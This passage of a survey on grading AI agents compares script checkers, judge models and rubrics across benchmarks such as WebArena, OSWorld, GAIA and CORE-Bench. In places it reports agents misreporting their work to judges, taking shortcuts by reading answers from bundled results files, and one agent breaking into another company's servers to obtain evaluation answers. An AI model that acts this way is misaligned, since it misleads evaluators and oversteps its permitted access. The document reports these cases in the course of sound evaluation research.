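The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both the scripts and the judge. Each model attempted fewer than 80 tasks, so the experts' gap amounts to seven tasks and could be partly due to chance. Claude's lead over Llama also shrank from 33 points to 12 when scripts graded the tasks.

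Many of the judge's false passes came from accepting the agent's own account of what it had done. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated this claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

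A test with the smaller model GPT-4o mini also suggests that judges rely on the agent's account. With a screenshot of the final page, this judge had a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 78.3%. With only the web addresses and the agent's actions and reasoning, it still had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9%. Adding the page's text to the screenshot lowered its precision slightly.

The experts' labels contain errors too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert rechecked 30 attempts from AgentRewardBench that the original experts had marked as successful, and rejected eight of them (27%). In one of the rejected attempts, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

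If 27% of all 295 successes were wrong, only about 216 would remain. The scripts' 197 passes would still be too few, but by about 9% instead of the third suggested by the original labels. The judge's 351 would still be too many, by over 60%. The 27% is a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of 30, with a 95% interval from 14% to 44%, and the second expert could also have been too strict.

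### Wrong failures and wrong passes

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, studied only attempts that scripts had marked as failed, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from public OSWorld runs. Two judge models from different companies labeled all 150. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 cases on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The remaining 46 kept the label that both models had given them.

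Of the 150 recorded failures, 23 (15.3%) should not have been counted as failures. In 16 of these the agent had completed the task, and in the other 7 the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures checked | False fails | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
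| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The same score can have different causes on WebArena and AssistantBench. WebArena's scripts rejected some acceptable answers, such as an agent's correct list of the forum posts that recommended a single book. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engine errors and tests meant to block bots, which a better script would not have fixed. OSWorld's scripts failed to recognize some valid solutions, and no agent could complete a task about the computer's battery because the virtual machine had no battery information.

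The samples for each benchmark are too small for a reliable ranking. WebArena's 5 out of 23 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 42%. The labels also involve judgment. On the 104 cases that people reviewed, including all the difficult ones, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one judge model to 20.2% for one human group.

The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it can't be added to an agent's score. If an agent scores 20% and 10.7% of its failures are false fails, its true score is about 8.6 points higher, before allowing for false passes. At a score of 80%, the same rate would add only about 2 points. But the rate probably rises as agents improve, because tasks with faulty scripts still count as failures, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

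Dong and colleagues examined only failed attempts, so they could not find any false passes. Zhu and colleagues looked for problems that let wrong answers through, and found that flaws in WebArena's string matching overstate performance by 5.2%. The findings seem to conflict, since the first implies that WebArena's scores are too low and the second that they are too high, but the two studies looked for different errors.

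Both findings can be true, because a script can pass failed attempts and fail successful ones. AgentRewardBench includes attempts that the scripts passed as well as ones they failed, so its results can show the net effect. For its 310 WebArena attempts, the published figures imply 17 false passes and 55 false fails. The false passes raise the score by 5.5 points, close to the figure from Zhu and colleagues, while the false fails lower it by 17.7 points. Together, they lower the score by about 12 points, from 38.4% to 26.1%.

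The false fails also make up 24% of the 229 failures the scripts recorded, close to the 21.7% that Dong and colleagues found in their sample from the same collection. Lù and colleagues chose tasks to cover every combination of website and type of check, so their mix of tasks differs from the full benchmark's. The balance could also differ for agents that are better at giving short answers in the expected format.

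WebArena Verified, a revised version from the software company ServiceNow, addresses both kinds of error. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as having audited tasks and reference answers, graders that always give the same verdict on the same result, and numbered versions of the data. Scores on WebArena Verified are not comparable with scores on the original WebArena, because both the tasks and the graders have changed.

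### The 90% claims on live websites

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, for agents including Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator. To test these claims, Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They ran six agents on it and had at least two people grade each attempt, with a third settling disagreements. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents, including Browser Use, scored between 28% and 31%.

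Several differences between the two evaluations contributed to the drop. WebVoyager's tasks were easier and often required little navigation. A language model had generated many of them from a smaller set. A single Google search was also enough to solve many of them. Xue and colleagues tested this with a simple agent that wrote one query, clicked on a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The researchers also told the six main agents not to use Google Search on the Online-Mind2Web tasks, which ruled out this shortcut.

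The third cause was WebVoyager's judge model, which read the agent's final reply. Agents often claimed to have met requirements they had not met, so the judge passed many attempts that had failed. When Xue and colleagues applied this judge to the Online-Mind2Web attempts, with GPT-4o as the model, only 73.9% of its verdicts matched human verdicts.

People graded the search agent's attempts, so its 51% doesn't reflect the judge's leniency. The figure does combine the other two causes, because a task that takes one search is also easy.

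On easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, human graders found that Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%. Operator's claim of nearly 90% is not far from its result on these tasks. The published averages imply that the other four agents succeeded on only about 55% of them. Easier tasks alone probably don't explain Browser Use's claim, which came from WebVoyager's own judge. Human grades for the original WebVoyager attempts would be needed to measure how much the easier tasks and the judge each contributed.

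### WebJudge and errors that cancel out

Xue and colleagues also designed a new judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key requirements. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and a minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots above a set threshold go on to the next step.
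3. The model receives the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final reply, which removes the main source of false passes in the WebVoyager judge. It also selects which screenshots to use, which keeps evidence from the middle of the attempt without overloading the judge model with images.

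With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of verdicts. Its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. This gap is smaller than the 14.3% disagreement on verdicts because false passes and false fails offset each other in a success rate.

A judge model's success rate for an agent can be close to the human one even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because false passes and false fails can cancel out. People gave SeeAct, an agent from early 2024, a success rate of 30.7%, and WebJudge gave it 30.0%, a difference of two attempts out of 300. Yet WebJudge agreed with people on only 85.3% of the attempts. The other 44 verdicts were wrong, and the figures imply 21 false passes and 23 false fails. For Claude Computer Use 3.7, WebJudge made 53 errors, but 40 were false fails and 13 were false passes, so the success rate it gave that agent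 was nine points too low.

Across all six agents, the published figures imply that WebJudge marked about 77% of real successes and 9% of real failures as successful. At these rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when an agent's true success rate is about 27%. Four of the six agents had true rates between 28% and 31%, which helps explain why the average gap was only 3.8 points. If the rates stayed the same, an agent with a true success rate of 90% would score only about 70%. The small average gap is therefore weak evidence of how accurately WebJudge would score today's stronger agents.

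The choice of model also affects whether the judge overstates or understates success. With GPT-4o, WebJudge overstated the success of all six agents, by 7.8 points on average, although its agreement with people was only two points lower. On AgentRewardBench, the o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0%, compared with 69.8% for the earlier GPT-4o judge. But it rejected so many real successes that the success rates it reported were off by an average of 10.5 points, slightly more than the scripts' were.

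### Single screenshots and whole trajectories

A judge that receives only the final screenshot can't check requirements the agent had to meet earlier, such as setting a filter that is no longer visible. On Operator's attempts, a GPT-4o judge with only the last screenshot agreed with people 71.7% of the time. WebVoyager's judge, which receives all the screenshots, reached 76.7%, and WebJudge, which selects the relevant ones, reached 81.8%. Agreement for the first two judges fell sharply as attempts became longer, and Operator often took more than 100 screenshots in one attempt.

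*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared two other ways of using the images. The benchmark has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps that hold one fictional user's messages, purchases and travel plans. One judge reads the whole trajectory in a single request. The other examines each screenshot separately and marks a requirement as met if any screenshot seems to show it. Both use the same written requirements, and people graded 128 attempts for comparison.

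The whole-trajectory judge agreed with people on 89% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.77. The screenshot-by-screenshot judge agreed on 80%, with a kappa of 0.61. It wrongly marked 188 of 1,094 requirements as met, compared with 79 for the whole-trajectory judge. It takes the most favorable result across all the screenshots, which makes such errors likely because each extra screenshot is another chance for a false pass. A requirement also stays marked as met even if the agent later undoes its work.

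The larger, more capable GPT-5.4 was a worse judge than GPT-5.4 Mini, the model that Jang and colleagues adopted. Its agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.51, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 rejected 27 attempts that the graders had accepted and accepted only one that they had rejected, so it put the agent's success rate at 20.3%, compared with the graders' 35.2%.

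The published judge's errors also depended on the type of task. Its only errors on single-app tasks were passing three attempts that people had failed, while on tasks that involved several apps it only erred by failing five attempts that people had passed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a correction based on one type of task could make the scores for another less accurate. The judge also agreed less with people on attempts by other agents, with a kappa of 0.49 on 32 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash.

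Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied whole-trajectory judging to longer desktop tasks in *OSWorld-Pro*. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. For every step in a set of agent trajectories, people recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the whole trajectory, with up to hundreds of screenshots, and answered the same questions. The judge cost less than a dollar per task on average.

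The judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% agreement between two independent human annotators. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals. On a measure that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, it scored 61.9% on feasibility, compared with 91.6% for people, and 74.7% on whether a step made progress, compared with 94.1% for people. The feasibility errors don't directly affect the benchmark's headline score, which uses human labels to decide which subgoals are possible.

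That score is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every feasible subgoal. The judge's 94.1% agreement is measured on individual subgoals, so it isn't the accuracy of these task verdicts. Tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average, and if the judge's errors were independent, it would get every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks of that length. The real figure is higher if errors cluster in difficult tasks, as they probably do, and some errors don't change the task verdict. Still, differences of a few points, such as that between Claude Opus 4.8 (77.7%) and Claude Opus 5 (75.7%), are too small to rank the models with confidence.

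A judge model given every screenshot still has only the information that appeared on the screen. Part of a file may be outside the visible window, for example, or two results may look the same in a screenshot but differ in the application's data. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such a judge with scripts that read the exact state of each application. Both used the same checklist to grade 120 completed tasks, which people also graded. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95.

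AgentRewardBench found the opposite, that a judge separated successes from failures better than the scripts did. The type of script probably explains much of the difference. Many of WebArena's scripts compare text and reject answers with unexpected wording, while those in *OpenComputer* inspect what the agent changed. WorkArena's scripts, which read database fields, also did well in both audits. Scripts work well when a program can read the task's result directly, and judges are more useful when the agent can express a correct result in many ways.

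### Side effects, repetition and route

An agent can pass a task even if it also buys several products that the user didn't ask for. The experts in AgentRewardBench recorded such side effects separately from success. The published figures imply that they found unnecessary and potentially harmful actions in 72 of the 1,106 test attempts (6.5%).

Judge models were very poor at identifying these side effects. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of the 72, but it flagged about 860 attempts in total. Only 7.7% of its flags were correct, hardly better than picking attempts at random. The most precise judge was correct in 14.1% of its flags and missed more than half of the side effects. A low rate of side effects reported by such a judge would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is safe to use.

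Repetition was easier to detect. The experts found that about half of the attempts contained a loop of actions that made no progress. The GPT-4o judge identified 96.9% of these attempts, with a precision of 80.4%. Dong and colleagues found that repeating an action that had no effect was the most common cause of genuine failure, accounting for 29.5% of cases. In one case, an agent clicked the same "ALL RESULTS" button 27 times while the page still showed no results.

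Dong and colleagues suggest detecting these loops without a judge model, by looking for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. They have not tested this, and they warn that the screen may also stay unchanged because a page is slow to load. Jang and colleagues tried a related rule that flagged three nearly identical actions in a row. It caught a weak model that swiped the same way 38 times, but it also flagged harmless scrolling by stronger agents.

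The process an agent uses to reach a result can matter too. If a task requires a particular program or method, a check of the finished file will also pass an agent that used a different one. In a more serious case cited by Wang and colleagues, an OpenAI agent broke into another company's servers to get the answers to an evaluation. But the process is harder to judge than the result. In all three settings that *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* tested, its automatic grader agreed less with people about the process than about the result.

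The step-by-step labels in OSWorld-Pro also show differences in efficiency that a success rate doesn't measure. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol needed an average of 4.9 steps for each subgoal it completed, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed 9.9, although their overall scores were within two points. When a subgoal was impossible, Claude Opus 5 stopped after an average of 9.5 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 after 39.8. Costs varied even more. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 74.4% at $0.51 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% at $9.56.

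## Matching a final answer against a reference

Some agent tasks end in a single fact or number, such as the accuracy that a paper's code produces. Evaluators can score these tasks by answer accuracy, the share of final answers that match a stored reference. This method takes few resources and works for almost any task with a short result. But the comparison can be too strict or too loose, the reference can be wrong, and an agent can sometimes get the answer without doing the work.

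### How long tasks end in short answers

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, and the stored answer is 90. Harder questions require information from several web pages, images or spreadsheets, but each still has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. The prompt includes instructions to put the answer on a marked last line and follow formatting rules, such as leaving out units.

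BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on a related benchmark, BrowseComp's question writers started with a fact and added clues until they believed nothing else fit. They also checked that a few simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could answer it within ten minutes.

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* from 90 published papers whose code they had managed to run. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. It passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and each task has at least one question that is hard to guess, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer.

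### Ways of comparing two answers

Graders compare answers in four main ways:

- Exact match after normalizing. A program removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, and then requires identical text. GAIA works this way, with different rules for numbers, words and lists.
- Numeric tolerance. The grader accepts any number close enough to the stored one.
- Word overlap. The answer gets partial credit for the words it shares with the reference.
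- A judge model with the reference. The model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Evaluators usually grade BrowseComp this way.

Exact match can reject a correct answer because of its format. One of GAIA's published sample questions asks for an astronaut's surname and a number of minutes, and tells the agent to use commas as thousands separators. The stored answer is "White; 5876", without a comma. An agent that follows the instruction will write "White; 5,876". A grader that removes commas from numbers will accept this, but one that splits lists at both semicolons and commas will get three items instead of two and reject it.

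Word overlap avoids such all-or-nothing results, but it can prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference (P) with the share of the reference's words found in the answer (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "12 March 1998". The wrong answer "12 March 1989" shares two of its three words and scores 0.67. The correct answer "the twelfth of March 1998" scores only 0.50.

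For numbers, the difficulty is choosing the tolerance. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which they would expect another run's result to fall. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

If the runs give 0.871, 0.873 and 0.875, the grader accepts anything from about 0.863 to 0.883. However, only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. When all three runs give the same number, the interval shrinks to that number. If the stored result is 0.87 and the agent reports the unrounded 0.8714, the agent fails even though it reproduced the result.

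A grader also has to extract the answer correctly before comparing it. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which a model or agent applies written rules to a case. In a set of tax questions from LegalBench, which models answer without tools, the grader accepts a number p for a stored answer r if

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

In one case the stored answer was $259,487 and a model answered $259,487.13. The grader deletes decimal points before comparing answers, so it treated the model's answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it. It also rejects every whole number when the correct answer is zero, including zero itself. Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and re-graded the same responses. Three models that had passed 8 or 9 of the 96 cases now passed between 87 and 91, and the model that had ranked first came last. The repaired grader is still lenient,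 since it would accept an answer $25,000 above the stored $259,487.

The grader for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves missing answers out of the average, which can raise a model's score. Gemma 4 31B produced no usable answer to 53 of 285 questions, and its score fell from 58.0% to 47.2% when Xiao and Cai counted the missing answers as wrong.

Scores on the same benchmark may also come from different grading methods. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) measures GAIA accuracy by exact match, while *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses a judge model on a subset of 103 text-only questions.

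### The CORE-Bench re-grading

In November 2025 the team behind HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini then submitted a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the same model scored 78%. Carlini also pointed out grading errors, and after three days of checking, the team raised the score to 95%, as Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

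Nine of the 45 tasks had faults. In some, the manual runs had all given the same result, so the grader rejected answers with tiny numerical differences. Others were vague enough to allow several valid interpretations, but the grader accepted only one. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight of these tasks as correct and removed the ninth because its code needs a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

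HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the two scores as 77.78% and 95.5%, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. The number of passes rose by seven, so one of the nine faulty tasks had apparently already counted as a pass.

Changing the scaffold had a larger effect than correcting the grades, but it did not help every model. These are the automatic scores:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
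|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Kapoor suggests the newer models may be better tuned for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions limit stronger models. The 95% is not comparable with the other scores in the table, because the leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The automatic grader may have rejected correct answers from the other agents too.

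These errors had been hard to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few of them got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later examined the trajectories of both passed and failed attempts and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In a typical shortcut, the agent could read the answer from a results file that came with the code, without running anything.

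Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks, added ten new ones and changed the grader to accept unrounded results. On the new 39-task version, Opus 4.5 scores 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a gap of about 8 points instead of 36. Faulty grading may explain part of the original gap, but the tasks and the model's reasoning settings also changed. The scaffold still makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which scores 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, only three came from rounding or format.

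### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect comparison will mark correct answers as wrong. Mialon and colleagues had two more people answer each GAIA question independently. Only 68% of the questions were sound as first written, and the team corrected or removed the rest. They acknowledge that some ambiguities may remain.

BrowseComp's method of writing questions makes errors likely, because it is easy to check that an answer fits all the clues but very hard to prove that nothing else does. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list eight problem questions they noticed while grading their own agents. Two names in the reference answers were misspelled, and five answers differed from the reference only in punctuation or in how they named the same thing. In the eighth case, a second person also fit all the clues. Eight questions can change a score by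 at most 0.6 points, but they did not search systematically for problems.

A more deliberate check found a higher error rate in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark that uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. In *FineVerify* (2026), a program flagged suspicious cases among 200 of the benchmark's questions, and two researchers reviewed each flagged case. They agreed on ten errors, or 5%, including inconsistent questions and questions with several valid answers. The benchmark's creators had already looked for flaws, and *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) describes a question that had mixed up two people with the same name. Errors in 5% of questions could account for half the failures of an agent that scores 90%, but they matter little for one that scores 30%.

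When a program generates the reference answers, one mistake in it can affect many tasks. RuleArena includes 300 tax cases in which the model has to fill in a form. On one line, the taxpayer subtracts credits from tax and enters zero if the result is negative. In one case the result was −$1,090, and the reference program carried it forward instead of entering zero. This gave a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703, so models that followed the form were marked wrong. Xiao and Cai's correction changed 27 of the 300 references and raised three models' scores by 5.0 to 8.3 points.

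Rerunning the reference program will not reveal such a mistake. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, contains questions about how much of a debtor's property is safe from creditors. In one case, a married couple has a car worth $48,900. Each spouse can protect $15,000 of its value, so together they can protect $30,000, but the program applies the exemption only once and stores $15,000. When Xiao and Cai reran the code on 300 cases, they reproduced every published answer, including the wrong ones, because the error was in the code itself.

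OpenExempt also gives these amounts to models as solved steps in later tasks. Xiao and Cai tested the effect on 69 cases, using a modified question and added assumptions about who owned what.

| Model | Published amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

All three models answered every case correctly when they received no amounts. With the published amounts, Haiku 5.5 got 19 cases wrong, so a reader might have concluded from its score that it was poor at applying the law. Each figure comes from a single response per case, so differences of one or two cases mean little.

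### Correct answers without the intended work

Two errors can cancel out and give a correct answer. DeonticBench, another benchmark in the audit, publishes reference programs alongside its cases. In one tax case, Alice is entitled to allowances of $2,000 each for herself and her dependent father. The program counts her father twice and leaves Alice out, which also comes to $4,000. The final tax is correct, so the grader accepts it. For a taxpayer with no dependents, the same method would give no allowance.

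An agent with web access may also find the benchmark's questions and answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in six sets of medical questions. In the worst-affected set, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Across the six sets, contamination raised scores by up to 4%. The study did not cover GAIA or BrowseComp, whose questions probably have fewer copies online than old exam questions do.

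Some models can answer search questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of six models on BrowseComp without tools, with four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they reached 73.0% and 69.8%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although their final scores were close.

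The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both sets of questions. BrowseComp accuracy therefore overstates how well these agents find information they don't already have.

### Guessing

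An agent can also match the reference by chance or, under a loose check like WebArena's, by listing several answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that agents may also pass tasks with an empty reference by guessing. Requiring one final answer stops agents from listing several, and CORE-Bench requires every answer to be right, which makes passing by chance rare.

Even when a lucky guess is unlikely, accuracy doesn't reward an agent for admitting that it doesn't know, because a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis rather than an agent benchmark, reports how often models guess in this situation. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

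Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 60%, so of the other 40 questions it answers 24 wrongly and declines 16. The second has a rate of 5%, so it answers two wrongly and declines 38. Their accuracy is the same, but someone who can't check the answers would be much safer with the second.

An agent's stated confidence may not help to identify its wrong answers. When Nadgir and colleagues asked agents for confidence ratings on the revised CORE-Bench, five agents passed 93% of their attempts but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. No agent's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

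### When answer matching works best

Answer matching is the best available metric when the answer is short, easy to check and stable over time, but hard to find or guess. A program can then grade thousands of attempts consistently, and a match is good evidence that the agent did the work.

*LiveBrowseComp* excludes facts that might change, such as a film's total box-office revenue. The researchers had several models suggest alternative answers to each question, and people checked whether any of them also fit. The researchers dropped a question if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes. The questions will still need regular replacement as newer models learn the facts.

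These requirements also limit what the metric can cover. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some GAIA questions seem unnatural because they need so much detail to have only one correct answer. A real user would ask a vaguer question, and a helpful assistant might cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy source. Evaluators can't grade those choices against a stored answer, so they need a rubric or a human reader.

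## Rubrics graded by a judge model

Two bankers can both value a company correctly while choosing different companies for comparison and arranging their spreadsheets differently, so a program can't grade a spreadsheet by comparing it with one stored answer. A single pass or fail would also give little information, because most such spreadsheets are partly right. Evaluators instead write a rubric of small criteria, have a judge model mark each one met or unmet, and combine the marks into a score. They grade long reports and attempts to replicate scientific papers the same way.

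### How marks become a score

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, set agents 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers. A task might call for a financial model in Excel and a slide deck that agrees with it, and the tasks took human bankers five hours on average. Experienced bankers wrote the rubrics, which have an average of 150 criteria per task. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and the score is

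score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose the weights in a rubric add up to 600. A deliverable that misses one critical criterion and meets all the others scores 98.3, and so does one that misses only ten nice-to-have criteria. Bankers had checked that missing any critical criterion would make the work unacceptable to share with a client, so the first deliverable is worth much less than the second despite having the same score.

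*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark built at OpenAI, arranges its criteria in a tree. The agent gets a machine-learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. The rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 criteria in total, and each rubric took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. The team kept dividing requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Some criteria cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its output matches the paper. Matching output would be enough to prove a replication, but the other criteria give partial credit to agents that fall short.

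Each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, a paper might have two experiments, weighted 2 and 1. In the first, the agent's code is correct and runs, but its results don't match the paper's. The results carry half of that branch's weight, so the branch scores 50%. The agent fully reproduces the second experiment, which scores 100%. The paper's score is then (2 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 3, or 67%. The headline score is the average over papers, so each paper counts for 5% of it, however long its rubric is.

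Partial credit can account for much of a score. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full rubrics and 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only the code criteria. In that version, code that looks right earns credit even if it would crash.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a judge model. For each criterion, it received the paper, the rubric and the ten files it had ranked as most relevant. They tested the judge by comparing its marks with those they gave by hand to five partial replications. With o3-mini as the model, the judge's marks matched theirs on 83% of criteria, and grading cost $66 per paper. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was also 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marks. The larger o1 reached an F1 of 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert and that its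 marks can change from run to run.

Five replications are a small test, and they may not resemble what agents submit, since the team made them from scratch or by editing the original authors' code. A judge that wrongly accepted 17% of unmet criteria would score a submission that met no criteria at about 17%, but the weakest agent scored 2.6%. The judge must therefore make far fewer such errors on weak submissions, partly because a submission without a script for running its code automatically gets zero on two of the three types of criteria.

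### Reading the trajectory, the text or the files

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges more thoroughly. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, uses 24 randomly chosen tasks from BankerToolBench, each with one attempt by Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5. The rubrics contain 2,464 criteria in total, with a median of 104 per rubric. Two practicing investment bankers opened the original files and independently marked every criterion. They agreed on 92.1% of the marks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected some other marks.

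In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met, so a judge that marked every criterion "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. Dücker and colleagues instead report F1 for the unmet criteria. Here, precision is the share of the judge's "unmet" marks that are correct, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks "unmet". A judge that always answers "met" has a recall of zero and therefore an F1 of zero.

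They compared four judges, which differ in what they can inspect:

- AutoRubric reads the agent's trajectory but can't open the finished files.
- Archipelago reads text that a separate program has extracted from the changed files.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens the files through a workflow that its designers fixed in advance.
- Gandalf, the team's own judge, works in a copy of the agent's workspace with the same software. It decides for each criterion which files to open and what to calculate.

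The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model. The cost covers one pass over all 24 tasks.

| Judge | Inspects | Wrong marks | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Trajectory | 11.1% | 0.80–0.86 | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | Extracted text | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, fixed workflow | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | Files, free choice of steps | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 |

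AutoRubric's F1 is a range calculated from its error rate, and the exact value depends on how many of its errors were missed faults.

Agent-as-a-Judge had access to the files and still did worst, so access alone was not enough. The F1 difference between Gandalf and Archipelago is too small to distinguish from chance. With GPT-5.4-Mini the difference was much larger, at 0.883 for Gandalf and 0.742 for Archipelago, so a comparison with one model may not hold for another.

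Gandalf is cheap largely because it marks about half a rubric in one session and can reuse what it has already read. When it marked only four criteria per session, a pass cost $71.85, with no clear gain in accuracy. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, one task cost $189, and the team stopped the run.

Error rates also varied with the type of criterion. AutoRubric misjudged 5.9% of criteria that checked a particular figure, since a trajectory records the agent writing that figure. Its error rate was 17.0% for visual presentation and 16.2% for accounting logic, which depend more on the finished file. Gandalf did little better on presentation, at 16.1%. All four judges had trouble tracing a value from one file or sheet to another, with error rates between 14.1% and 28.8%.

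A second set of tasks covered personal errands such as sending messages and booking appointments, with 396 criteria in total. The trajectory was more useful than extracted text on these tasks, since a sent message appears in the trajectory as a tool call but may not show up in the files. AutoRubric had an F1 of 0.934 at $1.43 per pass, close to Gandalf's 0.955 at $7.68. Archipelago's F1 fell to 0.842, mostly because it rejected criteria that the agent had met.

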